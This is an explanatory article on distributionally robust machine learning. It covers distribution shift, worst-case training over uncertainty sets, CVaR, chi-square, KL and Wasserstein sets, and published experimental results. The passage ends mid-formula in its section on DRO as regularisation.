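# Distributionally robust machine learning and the reliability of AI systems

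## What distribution shift is and what distributionally robust training aims at

Distributionally robust machine learning is a family of methods for training predictive models for use on data unlike their training data. A hospital may train a model on its own patients and pass it on to a hospital in another city, or a shop may train one on last year's customers and use it on this year's. In both cases, the distribution of the data, meaning how often each combination of inputs and outcomes occurs, can differ between training and use. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. Ordinary training makes a model good on average over its training data, while distributionally robust training considers a set of distributions that might plausibly occur in use and makes the model as good as possible on the one where it performs worst.

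The technical name for ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A model with parameters $\theta$ takes an input $x$, makes a prediction and incurs a loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$, a number that is large when the prediction is far from the true outcome $y$. Given $n$ training examples, ERM solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The statistical case for doing this is that if the examples are independent draws from a distribution $P$, their average loss approaches the expected loss under $P$ as $n$ grows. A model that does well on enough examples should therefore also do well on fresh draws from $P$. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this argument assumes the test data follow the training distribution. It gives no guarantee for a different distribution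 $Q$. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case, a yes-or-no task in which every outcome probability $p$ becomes $1-p$. The inputs look the same, but a model's accuracy falls from 92% to 8%.

### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$ can be written as $P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$ or $P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$. The textbook kinds of distribution shift change one factor in one of these products and leave the other factor fixed.

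In an invented example, a model predicts pneumonia from a single input, whether the chest X-ray shows a shadow. At the home hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients have a shadow. Of those 200, 160 have pneumonia, as do 40 of the other 800. The rule "predict pneumonia only if there is a shadow" raises 40 false alarms and misses 40 cases, so it is right for 92% of patients, and no other rule using this input does better. The table applies the rule to a second hospital, also with 1,000 patients, under three assumptions about what has changed.

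| | Patients with a shadow | Pneumonia among them | Pneumonia among the rest | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home hospital | 200 | 80% | 5% | 92% |
| Covariate shift | 500 | 80% | 5% | 87.5% |
| Label shift | 425 | 94% | 17% | 87.5% |
| Concept shift | 200 | 40% | 2.5% | 86% |

Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. The second hospital takes more severe referrals, so half its patients have a shadow, but a shadow indicates the same probability of disease as before. The rule is still the best available, and it loses accuracy only because more patients are now in the group where it errs more often. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes this kind of shift in medical imaging to differences in scanners, protocols and patient populations.

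Under label shift, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. Suppose an epidemic raises the share of patients with pneumonia from 20% to 50%, but the illness looks the same on X-rays, so 80% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones still have a shadow. Accuracy falls to the same 87.5%, but this time the model's probabilities are also wrong. A patient without a shadow has a 17% risk of pneumonia, while the model's estimate is 5%. A hospital can't tell from accuracy alone which of the two shifts it has, and it needs to know because they require different corrections. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), methods that correct well for a change in how images are acquired can fail when the change is in how common the disease is.

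Concept shift changes $P(Y\mid X)$ itself. Here the second hospital records pneumonia only after a laboratory test confirms it, which halves the number of recorded cases. The best rule using this input is now to predict pneumonia for nobody, which is right for 90% of patients, compared with 86% for the old rule. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls a change in class definitions annotation shift and warns that correcting it may take tedious relabelling. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Any guarantee therefore has to assume a limit on how much that relation can change.

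In subpopulation shift, the distribution is a mixture of groups, $\sum_k \alpha_k P_k$, and only the proportions $\alpha_k$ change. Suppose 900 of the home hospital's 1,000 patients are outpatients, for whom the rule is right 94% of the time, and 100 are in intensive care, for whom it is right 74% of the time. Its overall accuracy is then the 92% above, but at a hospital with equal numbers of each it would be 84%. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, distinguishes this from domain generalisation, in which the test data come from groups missing from training, such as a new hospital.

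Real distribution shifts rarely involve only one kind of change. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an American online retailer that trained a model to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. The training customers had all made their first purchase before the company launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, and the customers the model then scored had made theirs afterwards. The model's AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random customer who leaves above a random customer who stays, with 0.5 as chance) fell from 0.729 to 0.676. The mix of customers had changed, and so, apparently, had the relationship between one feature and the outcome. Before the promotion, large discounts sent by email were associated with customers leaving, and after it they were associated with customers staying.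 The evidence for this reversal is indirect, since it comes from comparing what two separately trained models relied on, but correcting for covariate shift alone would not fix a change of this kind.

### Training for the worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average over the training data with a worst case:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

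The set $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set, which much of the literature calls the ambiguity set. It usually contains all distributions within some distance, called the radius, of the training data. At radius zero, the set contains only the training distribution, and the formula reduces to ERM. The formula is attractive because its worst-case value bounds the model's expected loss on every distribution in $\mathcal{U}$. This guarantee covers the target distribution, which is the one the model encounters in use, only if that distribution lies in $\mathcal{U}$.

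One can read the formula as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner commits to $\theta$, and the adversary, seeing $\theta$, picks the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ on which that model does worst. Anticipating this, the learner chooses the $\theta$ whose worst case is least bad. The adversary is a mathematical device and need not correspond to a real opponent.

In the hospital example, the model that DRO selects depends on $\mathcal{U}$. The shadow rule errs on 6% of outpatients and 26% of intensive-care patients. Suppose a second model errs on 10% and 14%, respectively. At the home hospital, where one patient in ten is in intensive care, the first model's error is 8% and the second's is 10.4%, so ERM selects the first. Now let $\mathcal{U}$ contain every mixture of the two groups. The worst case for either model is a hospital with only intensive-care patients, where the errors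 are 26% and 14%, so DRO selects the second. If $\mathcal{U}$ instead contains only hospitals where at most a fifth of patients are in intensive care, the worst-case errors are 10% and 10.8%, and DRO selects the first. The choice changes when the permitted share passes a quarter. Neither version of $\mathcal{U}$ includes the hospital that changed its definition of pneumonia, so neither offers any protection there.

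Choosing $\mathcal{U}$ is therefore a claim about the world that the training data can only partly support. Duan and colleagues note that too broad a set makes the model overly conservative, while too narrow a set misses shifts that matter. They compare the accuracy given up in normal conditions to an insurance premium (2.4 percentage points for the home hospital, if it takes the second model). A flexible set can also bring no benefit. Hu and colleagues proved that in classification, DRO over a common family of such sets tends to produce a classifier that is optimal for the training distribution, which is roughly what ERM would have produced.

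### Spurious features and the accuracies that reveal them

Much of the interest in DRO comes from spurious features, which predict the outcome in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If the home hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that leaves a mark on the film, a model can score well by detecting the mark. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to test for this by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training data, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. An image classifier trained with ERM reached 97.3% average test accuracy, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

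That second figure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Average accuracy can stay high when worst-group accuracy is low because the groups that break the pattern are small. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, but the gap also appears in data that wasn't built to show it. On a dataset of sentence pairs, where words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions, Sagawa and colleagues measured 82.5% average accuracy and 65.7% worst-group accuracy.

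A different comparison is between in-distribution accuracy, measured on held-out data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on data from a shifted distribution. In the tumour-detection task of Koh and colleagues, ERM models scored 93.2% on new slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from another hospital, with a spread of five to six points between training runs.

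The shift may not account for the whole difference, the benchmark's designers explain, because the new data may simply be harder. In their wheat-counting task, the training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from North America, and wheat heads are difficult to detect wherever they grow densely. Keeping the test images fixed and changing the training data separates the two effects. A model that saw some North American fields in training scored 63.3% on the North American test, against 49.6% for one that had not, and this gap is due to the shift because the test images were the same. The tumour comparison above has no such control. These datasets also cannot be used to estimate how often shifts do harm, since Koh and colleagues selected tasks with large drops and left out several real shifts that caused none.

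### Outliers and attacks

Robust statistics, an older field, has nearly the opposite aim. Suppose five hospital stays last 2, 3, 3, 4 and 38 days, and we want one typical value. Minimising the average squared error gives the mean, 10 days. A statistician who suspects that the 38 is a typing error will discount it and might report the median, 3 days. DRO instead gives the 38 more influence. If the adversary may put any weights on the five records, the best answer under squared error is 20 days, halfway between the extremes, because the adversary will put all the weight on whichever record is farthest from the answer. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) objects more generally that DRO's worst case magnifies the influence of outliers.

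Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace the difference to timing. In robust statistics the damage happened before the analyst saw the data, which still hold information about the clean distribution, so the analyst can afford optimism and look for the most favourable plausible correction:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big],$$

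where $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of possible clean versions of the data. For the typical-value problem, a suitable $\mathcal{R}$ yields exactly the median. In DRO the change comes after the decision, when the analyst can no longer respond to it, hence the pessimism.

Which approach suits the 38-day patient depends on whether the record is an error or an early example of patients who will be common elsewhere, and the number alone is not enough to tell. Training data can contain both. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes a compromise called DORO, which drops the worst-fitting examples at each training step and applies DRO to the rest. This protects against errors but risks discarding the rare cases that DRO was meant to serve.

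Defence against attacks on single inputs is closer to DRO but still distinct. In such an attack, someone alters an image slightly so that the model misclassifies it, and the worst case is the most damaging alteration of that image. DRO's worst case is a whole distribution, which can differ from the training distribution without any image being altered, as when the mix of patients changes. The two overlap when DRO's uncertainty set includes distributions formed by moving individual data points, as in adversarial training.

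### Origins

Herbert Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958) dealt with a merchant who must order stock before demand is known. Scarf supposed that the merchant knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order that does best against the least favourable distribution with those two values. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place this work between two traditions in operations research, the mathematics of planning. Stochastic programming, which Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955, minimises expected cost under a distribution that the planner takes as known. Robust optimisation, from Soyster in 1973, drops probabilities and guards against the worst value in a set. DRO keeps the expectation from the one and the worst case from the other. (The min-max idea itself is older, and *Distributionally Robust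 Learning* (2021) follows it back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's game theory of 1944.)

For decades, most uncertainty sets followed Scarf's approach of fixing a few moments, such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets stayed wide no matter how much data the planner collected. In the 2010s, Ben-Tal and colleagues, and then Wang, Glynn and Ye, turned to sets containing every distribution within some radius of the observed data, which can shrink as the data grow. This suited machine learning, where samples are large and an image's mean and variance capture little of its content. It also helped explain older, standard methods for preventing overfitting. Blanchet and colleagues list ridge regression, the LASSO and dropout among the methods that solve a DRO problem for some choice of uncertainty set.

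## Worst cases made by reweighting the training data

An uncertainty set can vary the weights of the training examples while leaving the examples themselves unchanged. ERM gives each of $n$ examples the weight $1/n$. The adversary instead chooses non-negative weights $q_1,\dots,q_n$ that sum to 1 and make the weighted average loss as high as possible. Without a further restriction, all the weight would go to the example with the highest loss, and training would mean fitting the single hardest example. Useful sets therefore limit how far the weights can move from $1/n$.

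### Capping the weights or limiting their spread

One option is to cap each weight at $1/(an)$, where $a$ is a share between 0 and 1. The adversary does best by giving the maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses until the weights add up to 1, so the worst case is the mean loss of the worst share $a$ of the examples. This quantity is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance.

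The other option limits the total departure from equal weights, which an f-divergence measures:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(n q_i).$$

Here $nq_i$ is the ratio of an example's new weight to its old one, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The chi-square divergence uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, so it is half the mean squared deviation of the ratios from 1. Some papers omit the factor of one half, which doubles their radii. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses $f(t)=t\log t$.

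Suppose a model has ten training losses, eight of 0.1 and two of 2.0. The table shows the weights the adversary picks under several restrictions.

| Uncertainty set | Weight on each loss of 0.1 | Weight on each loss of 2.0 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights only (ERM) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| Chi-square, radius 0.1 | 0.0776 | 0.1894 | 0.82 |
| KL, radius 0.1 | 0.0756 | 0.1976 | 0.85 |
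| CVaR, worst 50% | 0.075 on average | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The restrictions differ in how an example's weight depends on its loss. Under chi-square, the weight rises linearly with the loss, except that the easiest examples get zero weight where the linear rule would give them a negative one. Under KL it rises exponentially, and under CVaR it jumps from zero to the cap.

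### From a game to an ordinary minimisation

A training algorithm that had to find the best $n$ weights for every candidate $\theta$ would be slow. Duality replaces the $n$ weights with one or two numbers. For CVaR, fix $\theta$ and write $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$. The adversary's problem is

$$\max_q \sum_i q_i \ell_i \quad \text{with} \quad 0\le q_i\le \frac{1}{an}, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

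The awkward part is the requirement that the weights sum to 1, because it ties them all together. Drop it, and instead charge a price $\eta$ for each unit of weight above 1 and refund $\eta$ for each unit below:

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i + \eta\Big(1-\sum_i q_i\Big) = \eta + \sum_i q_i(\ell_i-\eta).$$

For weights that do sum to 1 the extra term is zero, so the maximum of the new expression is at least as high as the old one. It is also easy to find, since each weight now matters only for its own term. An example with a loss above $\eta$ gets the full cap, and every other example gets nothing. Each price thus yields an upper bound on the worst case, and by linear-programming duality the lowest of these bounds is exact:

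$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{an}\sum_i (\ell_i-\eta)_+\Big\},$$

where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. With the ten losses and $a=0.2$, the price $\eta=0$ gives 2.4, $\eta=1$ gives 2.0 and $\eta=3$ gives 3.0. The minimum is 2.0, and any $\eta$ from 0.1 to 2.0 reaches it, because each of these thresholds separates the worst fifth from the rest.

An f-divergence set with radius $\rho$ needs a second price, $\lambda$, for moving away from equal weights. The same steps lead to

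$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0,\;\eta}\Big\{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\Big) + \lambda\rho + \eta\Big\}, \qquad f^*(s)=\max_{t\ge 0}\{st-f(t)\},$$

where the maximum over $t$ is the adversary's separate choice of each ratio $nq_i$. For a family of divergences that includes chi-square, Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, solve for $\lambda$ and are left with one variable. The chi-square version is

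$$\min_{\eta}\Big\{\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2\Big)^{1/2}+\eta\Big\}.$$

At radius 0.1, the best threshold for the ten losses is $\eta=-1.22$, which gives the value of 0.82 in the table. This threshold is below every loss, so every example keeps a positive weight. With KL divergence, $\eta$ is easier to eliminate, which leaves $\min_\lambda\{\lambda\log(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda})+\lambda\rho\}$.

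In all three cases, the problem no longer includes an adversary. The learner minimises jointly over $\theta$ and one or two extra numbers, and this joint problem is convex if the loss is convex in $\theta$.

### Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

The chi-square value also has a shortcut. Write each weight as $(1+d_i)/n$. The $d_i$ must sum to zero, and the radius allows their mean square to reach $2\rho$. The average loss rises most if $d_i$ is proportional to the gap between $\ell_i$ and the mean loss, which gives

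$$\text{worst case} = \text{mean} + \sqrt{2\rho}\times\text{standard deviation}.$$

The ten losses have a standard deviation of 0.76, and $0.48+0.447\times0.76$ is again 0.82. The formula is exact as long as it doesn't require a negative weight. In this example it is exact up to radius 2, where the eight small losses have weight zero and the worst case is 2.0. Beyond that it overestimates the worst case, and at radius 4.5 it gives 2.76, more than any loss in the data. Within its range, the formula shows that chi-square DRO favors the model with more even losses when two models have the same average loss.

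### Which groups the worst case covers

CVaR at share $a$ is at least as high as the mean loss of any group that makes up at least a share $a$ of the data. Spreading all the weight evenly over the group's members makes the weighted average equal to the group's mean loss. Each member then has a weight of at most $1/(an)$, which the CVaR cap permits. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, prove this bound and a corresponding one for chi-square sets. The bound holds even if nobody knows who belongs to the group, so CVaR is a candidate remedy when groups are unlabelled.

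The bound can be loose. If the ten examples come from two groups of five with one large loss in each, both groups have a mean loss of 0.48, but CVaR at 50% is 0.86 because the worst half of the data contains both large losses and matches neither group. A chi-square set includes a group with share $a$ of the data once its radius reaches $\tfrac12(1/a-1)$, which is 2 for a share of a fifth and 49.5 for one per cent.

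Protecting small groups also takes more data. Duchi and Namkoong consider divergences in which $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$. A smaller $k$ lets the adversary put more weight on a few examples. For $k\ge2$, which includes chi-square, the gap between the learned model's worst-case loss and the best achievable one shrinks at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$, apart from logarithmic factors. At $k=1.5$ the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, and they show that no method can improve on it in general. Halving the gap then takes about eight times as much data, rather than four times as much. More data is needed because the worst case depends on high losses so rare that a modest sample may contain none.

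Theory doesn't determine which divergence and radius to use. One heuristic from the same paper is to sort the training data by outcome into five equal groups, hold out a fifth of each, and choose the divergence and radius that give the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. This uses variation within the data as a stand-in for future shifts, but it gives no guarantee about them.

### Training on small batches

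Large models are trained on mini-batches, which are small random samples of the training data. The gradient computed on a batch equals the full gradient on average under ERM but not under DRO, because the worst examples in a small batch have lower losses, on average, than the worst in the whole dataset. Suppose batches of five are drawn from the ten losses, with replacement. CVaR at 20% is then the highest loss in the batch. A third of the batches contain no loss of 2.0, so the average CVaR over batches is 1.38, well below the true 2.0. The average rises to 1.54 with batches of 10 and 1.79 with batches of 50.

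Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) bounded how quickly this bias shrinks as the batch grows, in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. For CVaR with batches of size $n$ and losses between 0 and $B$, the bias is at most of order $B/\sqrt{an}$. It falls faster, like $1/n$, when a penalty proportional to the chi-square divergence replaces the fixed radius of the chi-square set. Neither bound depends on the size of the dataset, so with a large enough batch the number of gradient computations needn't grow with the dataset. Earlier guarantees for chi-square sets grew with the number of training examples or parameters.

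Their second method, multilevel Monte Carlo, gets the accuracy of a large batch while mostly using small ones. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient on a small batch and adds a correction from a larger sample of random size. Each time the sample size doubles, the probability of drawing it halves. To compute the correction, the algorithm takes the gradient on the whole sample, subtracts the average of the gradients on its two halves, and divides the result by the probability of drawing that size. On average, the correction equals the difference between the gradient on the small batch and the gradient on the largest permitted batch. The average number of examples needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the largest batch size.

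Levy and colleagues found that plain mini-batches were fastest in practice. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using images of digits and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To come within 2% of the best training loss, batches of 50 to 5,000 took 9 to 16 times less computation than full-dataset gradients on the digits and 27 to 36 times less on ImageNet. With the penalised chi-square objective on ImageNet, batches of 5,000 took 16.5 minutes and full-dataset gradients took 380. The multilevel method removed the bias but was slower than mini-batches because its gradients varied more. The convergence proofs assume a convex loss, so they apply to these linear classifiers but not to deep networks.

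On ImageNet's ten worst classes, DRO raised accuracy by about 4 points and lowered the log loss (a measure that also penalises overconfident probabilities) by 5–10%. Average accuracy fell by about a point. On the digits, DRO reduced the worst subgroup's loss by 17.5–27% relative to ERM but improved its accuracy only slightly.

### Experiments on rare and difficult cases

Duchi and Namkoong had earlier built the digit test from 60,000 images of handwritten digits, replacing up to a tenth of them with typed ones. Neither training method used information about which images were typed. The DRO models used a chi-square set with radius 50, large enough to include any group that makes up at least one per cent of the data. The table gives percentage error rates on typed test digits.

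| Typed share of training data | All digits, ERM | All digits, DRO | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, DRO | Digit 6, ERM | Digit 6, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 | 35.63 | 38.39 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 | 21.06 | 14.27 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 | 7.97 | 7.97 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 | 1.77 | 0.39 |

DRO lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.1–0.2 points. Its benefit on typed digits varied. At a 1% share of typed examples, it nearly halved the error on nines but did nothing for sixes. On the easy digit 3, it was slightly worse than ERM at the two smallest non-zero shares (7.19% error against 6.89% at a share of 0.17%). Adding typed examples helped far more than switching to DRO. Raising their share from 0.1% to 1% cut ERM's error from 12.14% to 6.01%, while using DRO at 0.1% cut it only to 10.40%.

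In a regression task, the models predicted a community's violent crime rate from 122 of its attributes. Over 50 random splits of the data, DRO's median error was similar to or slightly higher than that of standard regularised regression, but its maximum error was much smaller, a trade-off that the theory predicts.

The results of a third task, identifying 120 dog breeds from photographs, are harder to interpret. Duchi and Namkoong counted a prediction as correct if the right breed was among the model's top five. DRO reached 17% accuracy on its hardest breed, against 3% for ERM on its own hardest, but overall accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%. Protecting against a worst case should reduce average accuracy, so much of this gain probably has another source. Duchi and Namkoong suggest that DRO acted as a regulariser, reducing overfitting to a training set with only 100 images per breed.

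### Inputs that never occur in training

Reweighting can't add examples that are missing from the training data. If the data has no typed digits, every distribution in an f-divergence set gives them probability zero, whatever the radius. In the top row of the digit table, which shows this case, DRO has a small overall advantage over ERM, but no guarantee supports it, and DRO made more errors than ERM on the digit 6. The same problem would apply to hospital scans from a type of scanner missing from the training data. Sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points have to move, can include unseen inputs, though Duchi and Namkoong note that these sets are harder to compute with.

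For inputs that occur in the training data, reweighting can change their relation to the outcome as well as their mix. For example, the second hospital halved its pneumonia count by requiring a laboratory test. Reweighting the home hospital's 1,000 patients reproduces the second hospital's distribution at a chi-square radius of about 0.105, so a guarantee over a set of radius 0.11 covers the second hospital. The shadow rule errs on 8% of patients at the home hospital and 14% at the second, which is below its worst-case error of 20.7% over the set.

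### When DRO picks the same classifier as ERM

Despite the guarantee, DRO keeps the shadow rule, just as ERM does. "Predict pneumonia for nobody" would be right more often at that hospital, but its worst-case error over the same set is higher, at 38.8%. Hu and colleagues proved that DRO always chooses the same model as ERM when the loss is the classification error itself, unless the set is so large that the worst-case error reaches 100%. With this loss, each example counts as 0 or 1, so the adversary can raise the error only by shifting weight from correct predictions to wrong ones. How much it can raise the error depends only on the share of wrong predictions, so the model with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error. Once the worst-case error reaches 100%, DRO can no longer distinguish between models.

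Classification error changes in jumps, so algorithms usually minimise a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues extended the result to the common substitutes under strong assumptions: unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent any function, and a differentiable $f$. DRO then has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. They also proved a weaker result for finite data and a limited model. If the model outputs a single number, as in two-class problems, any solution that DRO training settles on is also a solution for ERM with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to large errors.

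These theorems don't rule out the gains on typed digits. That experiment measured error on one particular group, not error under the worst reweighting. Also, a linear model that can't fit every image has to trade errors on some examples against errors on others, and a steeper loss changes that trade-off. However, Levy and colleagues found that DRO improved continuous measures such as log loss much more than classification error, as one would expect from Hu and colleagues' analysis.

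The proposed remedy is to have the user sort the training data into categories, for example by outcome or source, and let the adversary change only the weights of whole categories. Reweighting labelled groups follows the same idea. If the categories are outpatients and intensive care patients, DRO could select a model with higher average error, which it never does when the adversary can reweight individual patients by their errors.

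Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets with a KL radius of 0.5, using outcome classes as the categories. Unrestricted DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight. Under the worst-case class proportions, the restricted version had a lower error than ERM on seven datasets and essentially the same error on the eighth. On a letter-recognition task, this worst-case error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for unrestricted DRO and 22.5% for restricted DRO. Restricted DRO's ordinary error on that task was 19.3%, compared with 14.3% for ERM. The test reweighted the data in the same way as the training had, so these results apply when the user has correctly guessed the form of the shift.

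### Outliers

Zhai and colleagues observed DRO's sensitivity to outliers on COMPAS, a real dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. DRO was less accurate than ERM, and its test accuracy fluctuated during training. They then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time discarding the 200 that an ERM model fitted worst, and DRO became accurate and stable. This alone doesn't prove that errors in the data caused the problem, since the removed examples may have been correct but unusual. The researchers got stronger evidence by flipping a fifth of the remaining labels at random, which made DRO inaccurate and erratic again but barely hurt ERM's performance.

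Their remedy is DORO, the compromise between DRO and robust statistics. It drops a share $\epsilon$ of each batch, and the user chooses $\epsilon$. In the ten-loss example, setting $\epsilon$ to 20% removes both losses of 2.0 and lowers the worst case from 2.0 to 0.1.

Zhai and colleagues tested it on COMPAS, CelebA (detecting blond hair in photos of faces) and CivilComments (detecting toxic online comments). The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

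| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved on plain DRO in every comparison, though the 95% intervals overlap on CivilComments and for chi-square on CelebA. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, it reduced the standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy between passes through the data from 21.5 points to 16.8, still about twice ERM's 8.6. Average accuracy could be much lower than ERM's. On CelebA, ERM averaged 95.0%, while chi-square DRO averaged 83.9% without DORO and 82.2% with it.

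Two details of the experiments weaken the case for using these methods when the groups are unknown. The researchers trained the models without group labels but used the labels on validation data to choose among them, and none of the label-free selection rules they tried was satisfactory. The best CVaR share with DORO on CelebA was 25%, although the smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of the data. A guarantee for groups of at least a quarter of the data doesn't cover that group, so the bound doesn't explain its improvement.

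Zhai and colleagues proved that an exact minimiser of the DORO objective comes close to the best worst-case loss on the clean data, but their algorithm may not find that minimiser. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee, and that its rule of discarding the highest losses can fail even when estimating a mean from contaminated data.

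## Worst cases made by moving the data points

To bring unseen inputs into the uncertainty set, the adversary can move data points instead of changing their weights. Suppose a small training set contains patients aged 30, 40, 50 and 60, and another hospital has patients aged 35, 45, 55 and 65. No reweighting of the first four ages produces the second four, yet moving each patient by five years turns one group into the other. The Wasserstein distance measures similarity in this way, as the cost of transporting one distribution onto another:

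$$W_c(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[c(z,z')\big].$$

Here $c(z,z')$ is the cost of moving one unit of probability from $z$ to $z'$, and $\pi$ is a transport plan, a joint distribution with marginals $P$ and $Q$. If cost is measured in years, moving everyone up by five has an average cost of 5. Moving the 30-year-old to 65 and everyone else down by five also turns $P$ into $Q$, but the average cost is 12.5. The distance is the lowest average cost of any plan, which is 5.

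### Which shifts count as small

A Wasserstein set of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution within transport cost $\rho$ of the training data, including continuous ones. This is an advantage with continuous measurements such as blood pressure. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that a KL set around a finite sample contains no continuous distribution. The KL set therefore excludes the true distribution of such a measurement, whatever the radius.

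Even where KL and Wasserstein sets are both available, they rank shifts differently. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, give an example with the grey levels of a photograph. In a copy of the photograph, the black pixels are somewhat lighter and the white pixels somewhat darker. By KL divergence, the original is 5.05 from the copy, while a picture too dark to show much detail is only 2.33 away. Any KL set around the copy that includes the original must therefore also include the dark picture. By Wasserstein distance, the original is closer, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark picture. KL divergence compares the frequency of each grey level separately, so it does not account for how similar levels 100 and 101 look.

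The example suits transport because poor contrast moves each pixel by a small amount. But a change in the mix of patients can be a large Wasserstein shift even when no individual scan looks unusual. If the share of intensive-care patients at a hospital rises from 10% to 50%, 40% of the probability has to move the whole distance between outpatients and intensive-care patients.

### Putting a price on movement

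The adversary's problem looks harder than before, since it now ranges over all possible inputs. Duality again makes it manageable. The data points depend on one another only through their shared movement budget $\rho$. Replace the budget with a price $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost, and each point can move independently:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_z\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\,c(z,z_i)\big]\Big\},$$

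where $\hat P$ is the training sample and $z=(x,y)$. Each point goes wherever the increase in loss most exceeds the transport charge. Gao and Kleywegt proved this equality for very general spaces and losses. They also showed what the worst case looks like when one exists. Every training point moves to a single new location, except that one point may split between two, so the worst-case distribution needs at most $n+1$ locations.

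Now suppose that the cost is ordinary distance and that the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that it rises by at most $L$ per unit of distance. At the price $\lambda=L$ no move is profitable, so every point stays where it is and the dual expression becomes

$$\text{worst case} \;\le\; \text{mean loss} + \rho L.$$

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved that this holds with equality if the loss is convex, the points can move anywhere, and $L$ is the steepest slope that the loss reaches.

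### DRO as regularisation

Take linear regression with one input, weight $w$ and absolute loss $|y-wx|$, and let only the inputs move. Moving an input by one unit changes the loss by at most $|w|$. If $w=2$, the mean loss is 0.5 and the radius is 0.1, the worst case is $0.5+0.1\times2=0.7$. The adversary can reach it by moving every input by 0.1 in the direction that increases the error. For a general weight, DRO solves

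$$\min_w\Big\{\frac1n\sum_i|y_i-wx_i|+\rho|w|\Big\},$$

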